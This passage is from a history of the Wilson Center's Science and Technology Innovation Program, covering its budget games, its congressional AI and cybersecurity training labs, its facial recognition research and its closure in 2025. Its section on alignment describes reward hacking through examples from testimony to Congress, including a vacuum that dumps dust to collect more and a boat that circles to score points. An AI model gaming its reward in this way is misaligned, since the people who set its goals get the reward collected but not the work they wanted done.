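The program's first well-known budget game was Budget Hero, in which players decided on federal spending and taxes. Around 2015 STIP began to revise it with the Hutchins Center on Fiscal and Monetary Policy at the Brookings Institution. The revised game was apparently the Fiscal Ship, which was already online when the Environmental Law Institute announced Rejeski's move in May 2016. Newbury therefore took over an existing game, which Newbury maintained and promoted.

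Players of the Fiscal Ship start with a set of policy goals and must choose measures that meet them while reducing the national debt, though a measure that helps with a goal may cost money. In Marketplace's *At the Federal Games Guild, video games and public policy play together*, Newbury said that the game stops players who set goals that are too hard, and that most of the time they can succeed in about 14 moves. Marketplace host Kai Ryssdal told her he had found the game "superhard". She had played it with groups ranging from middle school students to members of Congress.

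Newbury had studied video game audiences and esports for her doctorate in communication at Cornell University. She accepted that a game can't teach economics the way a graduate course does, but she expected more people to play her game than to read a 25-page policy brief.

She was very likely right. The Wilson Center's *Elizabeth M H Newbury* reports that over 3 million people had played its budget games. The figure is for "budget games" in the plural, so it probably includes Budget Hero and can't be taken as the audience of the Fiscal Ship alone. The Center's *Budget Justifications for the Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) put the reach of the whole initiative at over four million people, and the Center repeated that number a year later.

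These are large audiences for a think tank, but the Center did not explain how it counted them, so a person who opened the game for a minute may count the same as one who finished it. The totals also don't show whether players understood the budget better afterward. A quiz before and after the game would have been a simple way to find out, at least in classrooms.

Newbury's other projects included the Plastic Pipeline, a prototype game about policies on plastic waste, and a workshop on disinformation for legislators. She also chaired the Federal Games Guild, an informal group of people interested in games about government and public policy. It began during the Obama administration and later moved to the Wilson Center. More than 100 people from federal agencies took part, looking for ways to use games and related technology in their own work. Newbury cited the Centers for Disease Control and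 Prevention, where colleagues had built virtual reality training that let laboratory workers and coal miners practice dangerous tasks safely.

In her second post, as a senior program associate in STIP, she covered AI, quantum technology and the supply of skilled workers. She was especially interested in science education and in who gets into technical jobs.

### Kellee Wicker's priorities

Before joining the Center, Wicker worked in politics and nonprofits, most recently as chief operating officer of NewDEAL, which supports moderate state and local officials across the United States. The Wilson Center credits her with helping to increase its fundraising and press coverage. She had master's degrees in public policy and Latin American studies, and had written about education reform in Brazil, Uruguay's political system and technology that could reduce the damage from climate disasters. She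 also had technical experience outside her degree subjects, including robotics, data analysis and web design.

In *Science and Technology Innovation Program*, a Wilson Center interview introducing her as director, Wicker talked about AI, other emerging technologies, serious games and the Technology Labs. She wanted STIP to reach audiences "from middle school classrooms to the Hill". She largely planned to continue the work she had inherited, with more emphasis on explaining technology to non-specialists.

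The program nevertheless planned to cover eight areas in 2023–2024: AI, security in space, open science, public health, digital assets such as cryptocurrency, semiconductors, disinformation, and diversity in science and technology. Wicker's staff planned meetings of federal agencies on open science and a gathering of international experts on preparing for the next health crisis. In the following year's request, the Wilson Center dropped public health and diversity as separate areas and added quantum technology. It also planned games about neural networks and bias in AI systems.

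The program had a small staff for the eight areas it listed. The Wilson Center's *Program Staff & Scholars* names only six staff members besides Wicker, five of them with "former" in their titles. Outside fellows added some expertise, for example on semiconductors, but the program is unlikely to have had a full-time specialist in every area.

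## How did the program turn to AI and cybersecurity, and why did its work stop in 2025?

The program took up AI and cybersecurity in two ways. Meg King taught both subjects to government staff, at first through a separate unit of the Wilson Center, and STIP researchers who had worked on biotechnology and citizen science began to write about AI. The work stopped in April 2025, when the Trump administration cut the whole Center to the minimum the law required. There is no sign that officials objected to STIP in particular.

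Neither AI nor cybersecurity was prominent in the program under Rejeski. In November 2014, STIP's page on the Wilson Center website featured a guide to communicating synthetic biology, a forum on citizen science and climate change, and interviews about the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science.

### The Technology Labs

King's unit, the Digital Futures Project, offered guidance to "policymakers navigating a world they didn't build", according to the Wilson Center's *Digital Futures Project*. It was best known for its training. Jane Harman, the Center's director and a former member of Congress, proposed a cybersecurity course after a similar one on foreign policy attracted interest from congressional staff.

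The first series of King's Technology Labs began in January 2016. Later sessions already had a waiting list, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Think tank to school Hill staffers on cyber* (2016). King said the technology frightened people who didn't understand it, and that she wanted to remove "that scary factor".

The cybersecurity series lasted six weeks. Technologists and scholars explained how networks work, what defends them, who attacks them and with what tools. Each week also included a tabletop exercise, in which groups of participants acted out a scenario that emphasized the role of Congress, according to the Wilson Center's *Congressional Cybersecurity Lab*.

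By 2019 STIP was running a series on AI as well. It later added an advanced series for people who had finished the first. The Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* lists the basic topics, and an undated application form from the Wilson Center lists the advanced ones:

| AI Lab | Advanced AI Lab |
|---|---|
| Introduction to AI | Development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) |
| Bias, transparency and fairness | AI safety and security |
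| Workshop in data science and machine learning | Deepfakes, disinformation and democracy |
| National security and innovation | AI and cybersecurity |
| China and AI | AI and scientific discovery |
| Applications of AI | AI and open source |

The AI Lab was free and had separate series for congressional and executive branch staff, mostly at middle and senior levels. Participants worked on computers themselves. King (2021) told a House committee in *Prepared Testimony of Meg King* that some used a language model to draft legislation. Others watched an image generator turn a human face into a monster. Participants also used a simple model to predict whether a package would arrive on time, then changed variables such as its weight and the month of purchase to see whether the prediction improved. These exercises let people with no technical training see firsthand that the systems could fail.

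By March 2024 the Wilson Center counted more than 1,000 alumni of the Labs. Its *FAQ* gives a limit of 25 participants per series, so reaching that total would have taken at least 40 full series in about eight years, or five a year. That pace is plausible, since the Center scheduled three AI series for the second half of 2024. The total measures attendance, not whether participants wrote better laws or regulations. Still, several times a year the Labs brought to the Center the congressional audience that Rejeski's group had had to look for.

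### From biotechnology and citizen science to AI

In November 2017 STIP published an introduction to AI for policymakers. Two of its four authors came from the program's older subjects, Anne Bowser from citizen science and Eleonore Pauwels from the governance of biotechnology. Pauwels had recently co-written a brief on competition between the United States and China in AI and genomics. By then she directed what the introduction calls STIP's "AI Lab", probably the Anticipatory Intelligence Lab rather than King's training series.

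The background of Bowser, Sloan and colleagues shows in their 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence*, which recommended "human computation", where people do the parts of a task that software cannot. One example was stardust@home, a citizen science project whose 30,000 participants found five particles of interstellar dust among a million images. Another was a Nissan system in which a driverless car that couldn't handle a situation sent its data to a call center, where a person worked out what was happening and guided the car remotely.

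The approach was sensible for tasks that software did badly. But a third author, Pietro Michelucci, specialized in it and directed the Human Computation Institute, so he had a stake in the recommendation.

Bowser and her co-authors also advised against centralizing regulation or expanding it dramatically. They preferred, for example, to leave medical AI to the Food and Drug Administration and driverless cars to the road safety agency. They wrote that experts agreed, but their main evidence was a report by a Stanford panel. They still wanted safety guidelines, procedures for investigating accidents, and systems whose decisions people could examine. For public consultation, they pointed to ECAST, the citizen deliberation network that STIP had helped found under Rejeski.

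The introduction is now mostly useful as a record of opinion in 2017. It said that press coverage exaggerated what AI would soon do, that faster computers explained the boom more than new ideas did, and that full automation of driving might take decades. It also said that AI could already pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a person in conversation that it is human, but it cited Turing's earlier paper on computable numbers, which does not describe the test.

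### Transparency and facial recognition

STIP's work on AI became more specific in 2021. In July, Bowser, Carmona and Fordyce (2021), in *Unpacking Transparency to Support Ethical AI*, examined a word that governments and companies used constantly and rarely defined. Bowser had already left for NatureServe, where she was then chief of staff, and her co-authors had been interns at STIP. They distinguished five ways of making AI transparent, each with its own weakness:

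| Strategy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and consent | People learn that an automated system will judge them and can agree or refuse | Few people read official notices, and receiving a notice is not the same as agreeing |
| Risk management | An agency or developer identifies likely harms and ways to reduce them | Voluntary assessments have little force without law behind them |
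| Openness | Developers publish data, code or records of how they built the system | Publication can expose private information or security flaws |
| Explainability | The system or its developer shows how it reached a decision | Many modern systems are too complex to explain easily |
| Testing | Evaluators measure performance, ideally against a common standard | Most testing is voluntary and misses some ethical problems |

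Bowser and her co-authors recommended combining several strategies according to who needed the information and when. An engineer checking a system before release needs different facts from someone denied a loan by that system. They also warned that transparency doesn't justify trust unless someone can act on what it reveals.

The best evidence was the Federal Bureau of Investigation's use of facial recognition, which began in 2011. A disclosure law was in force throughout, but the public remained uninformed for five years because the Justice Department relied on a 1999 notice about fingerprint searches and didn't publish the required privacy notice about facial recognition until 2016.

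Their account of how face masks affected facial recognition is less reliable. They reported that masks raised the rate of false matches, in which a system takes two people for the same person, from 0.3 percent to about 3 percent for the best algorithms and 30 to 40 percent for weaker ones. They probably named the wrong kind of error, because a mask is more likely to stop a system from recognizing the right person. At a border, that error delays a traveler, while a false match may admit an impostor.

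They concluded that voluntary measures were probably not enough and that policymakers should provide more guidance. This position was firmer than the program's 2017 warning about regulation, but the two are compatible because a government can require disclosure without creating a central AI regulator.

The second paper belonged to a research program called Beyond Bans. Several lawmakers had proposed restricting facial recognition, especially in policing. In *Announcing Beyond Bans*, STIP staff objected that narrow bans did not address the technology's spread into airports, cars and social media, or account for its benefits.

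Bowser, King and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 experts at nine institutions, mainly companies, for *Broadening the Conversation around Facial Recognition*, published that November. They limited the study to consumer uses where people know about the system and can reasonably refuse it, such as unlocking a phone.

The interviews show how companies handled problems that general principles don't settle. All of the companies checked business partners before selling to them. Many refused to develop facial recognition for real-time surveillance or predictive policing. Some designed screens that hid weak matches so that users wouldn't act on them. Two companies described a conflict between fairness and privacy. Developers can reduce bias by collecting photographs of more varied faces, but IBM had been sued over photographs it released for this purpose. Both companies cited the case in explaining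 why they put privacy ahead of collecting more data.

The companies also wanted federal guidance on acceptable uses and lawful data collection, and a larger role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already tested facial recognition systems. One interviewee called self-regulation "a risky game". A single national policy would have spared the companies a growing number of different state laws.

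These requests were useful to policymakers, but the study couldn't settle whether facial recognition should be banned. Companies that sell the technology have a reason to prefer guidance to bans. The researchers also chose uses that people can refuse, which left out most of the cases that had led to calls for bans. They wrote that the Center kept full independence over the research, but they did not name a funder.

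### Testimony and other digital subjects

On October 13, 2021, King testified before the House Financial Services Committee's task force on AI. She argued that companies had little incentive to build ethics into their products, because a competitor could release a similar product first, and that most published principles were too vague to help. She asked the committee to concentrate on whether companies could explain their systems, what data they used, how they tested the systems, and what happened over a system's whole life.

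Her clearest example was a hypothetical person who loses a job in the pandemic. Incorrect data delays the person's unemployment benefits, and the rent is late. The landlord sues and loses, but the lawsuit enters the public record and leads other landlords to refuse the person. Advertising systems show the person only lower-paid jobs, and a lender's system makes it harder to finance the car needed to reach one. The example shows how an early mistake can pass from one system to the next when nobody is responsible for correcting it. King also told the committee that no enforceable standards existed for testing AI. In her spoken remarks, she said STIP would begin training members of Congress individually the following month.

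Bowser advised the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body created by Congress, on subjects including governance and bias. Her Wilson Center biography calls her a "friend" of the commission but does not describe her advice, so it is unclear whether she influenced its recommendations. Elizabeth Newbury, who covered AI and the supply of skilled workers for STIP, also wrote about deepfakes, according to the Wilson Center.

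King's publications were closer to national security. The Wilson Center lists her memos on cryptocurrency and on ransomware and Russia, and the Technology Labs later added a series on digital assets for congressional staff. The Digital Futures Project also published a report on Open RAN, a set of technical standards for 5G mobile networks. Supporters presented the standards as a way to keep the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE out of networks, and the report examined whether they could do that.

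### AI under Kellee Wicker

The program's mission statement changed along with its subjects. Under Rejeski, the mission was to explore the frontier of science and technology and bring new tools to policy problems. In 2021, STIP still used the phrase "foresight to the frontier". Under Wicker, the Wilson Center described the program as a "bridge between technologists, policymakers, industry, and global stakeholders" that would demystify science and technology.

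Rejeski's staff had spent much of their time producing new information, such as product inventories and opinion polls. Wicker's mission put more weight on explaining technology and bringing people together. AI was the first of seven subjects in the program's plan for 2024–2025, and her staff also ran an "AI Primer" series for Congress with the Congressional AI Caucus.

Her most ambitious AI project was a public exercise in red teaming, or trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. STIP joined government agencies and other organizations to hold it at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference, in August 2023. The organizers wanted students and other newcomers to test nearly every leading AI model. Wicker's staff planned to publish on how such testing could make AI safer and why a varied group of testers would find more problems. The Center's budget request of March 2024, seven months after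 the event, still described it as a plan and gave no results.

Wicker also planned events on semiconductors, the chips AI depends on. Her staff wanted companies and officials to examine the effects of federal subsidies and export limits in time to inform the government's next decisions.

### Alignment and catastrophic risk

No known STIP publication took AI alignment or catastrophic risk as its main subject. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. The program touched on alignment several times, mostly in passing.

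The 2017 introduction gives one paragraph to the "singularity", which it defines as the moment when "AI sentience becomes superhuman". This definition confuses consciousness with capability, since a system could be dangerously capable without being conscious. The introduction acknowledges that such an event could threaten humanity's existence, but says scientists by and large thought the benefits of continued research outweighed the risks. It cites a survey in which 52 percent of respondents expected superintelligence to be good for humanity and 31 percent expected it to be bad, which is poor reassurance when nearly a third expect a bad result. It also expresses the hope that keeping people inside AI systems would leave humans "ultimately in control", but doesn't explain how this would work once the systems became far more capable than the people.

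King came closer to the technical problem in her 2021 testimony, where she discussed reward hacking. Developers often train a system by giving it a numerical reward for doing well, and in reward hacking the system finds a way to collect the reward without doing what they wanted. Her examples included a vacuum cleaner that throws out the dust it has collected so that it can collect more, and a boat in a racing game that circles in place to gain points and never finishes the race. She quoted a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and others, who explained that designers choose a reward with certain situations in mind and that the same reward may lead to bad behavior in new ones.

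This was a good problem to put before Congress, but King's solution was weak. She proposed a framework of ethics for developing and distributing AI. A framework could require developers to look for reward hacking, but they would still have to work out how to write a reward that works in situations they haven't imagined. She began by calling the real risks "more subtle than a dystopic future populated by robot overlords", and described the AI of the time as impressive but narrow.

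The Advanced AI Lab later included a full session on AI safety and security, and the red teaming exercise covered a practical part of it. Safety therefore seems to have become more important to the program by its last two years.

### The shutdown

On March 14, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring the Wilson Center and several other federal bodies to cut back to the legal minimum. The administration said it wanted to reduce the federal bureaucracy and considered these bodies unnecessary.

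About two weeks later, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk, arrived at the Center. The Center's president, Mark Green, a former Republican congressman, stepped down that week, and Natasha Jacome replaced him. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk's task force shuts down DC think tank Wilson Center*, relaying reporting by the *New York Times*, quoted a White House official as saying that Green had "resigned voluntarily".

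On Thursday, April 3, the Center cut off email for about 130 employees and put them on paid leave, and they expected to lose their jobs soon afterward. Only five posts remained: the president, two federal employees and two researchers on fellowships. Other fellows received termination notices. Bravender (2025) reported in *Inside Trump's takedown of a prominent DC think tank* that a discussion of wildlife trafficking in Latin America, planned for that day, never took place. On April 7 the Wilson Center (2025) told its members that it was ending its planned programming and would keep "a few fellowships". STIP's work at the Center also ended.

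Supporters valued the Center as a nonpartisan source of ideas and talent, and were shocked at the speed of the closure. The Center's finances also weaken the case for closing it to save money. Congress supplied only about 30 percent of the budget, recently $15 million a year, and closing the programs could save no more than that. The closure also ended work that private donors had chosen to support, and the *Times* reported that the Center would return private donations. Donors could still pay for the same work elsewhere, but a new host would first have to rebuild the staff and contacts.

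The Center had cited its charter as a safeguard of its independence, but the charter now protected only the few functions it specifically required. STIP's outside funding did not protect the program either, because STIP belonged to an institution that the president could order to shrink.

*Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze* (Bravender, 2025) described the Center as "a shell of its former self" by September 2025. Jacome called the previous months a transition period, and the smaller organization was planning its future within the limits of the order.

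### The move to Meridian

Wicker moved to the Meridian International Center, a nonpartisan organization in Washington that runs diplomatic exchanges and training, as vice president for technology, innovation and space. On October 24, 2025, Meridian International Center (2025) announced a new center for those subjects, led by Wicker. Its planned work included AI and cybersecurity, which STIP had also covered.

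The Technology Labs also moved to Meridian International Center. Meridian's *The Meridian Tech Labs* dates the training to 2016 and counts 1,500 alumni, a total that must include people who trained at the Wilson Center. Meridian kept the free six-week format and the series on AI and cybersecurity. It also opened the training to diplomats, whom the Wilson Center had not admitted, with a two-day pilot course on AI and AI safety. In the fall of 2026 Meridian was still offering the Advanced AI Lab to American government staff, with sessions on safety, cybersecurity and AI's economic effects.
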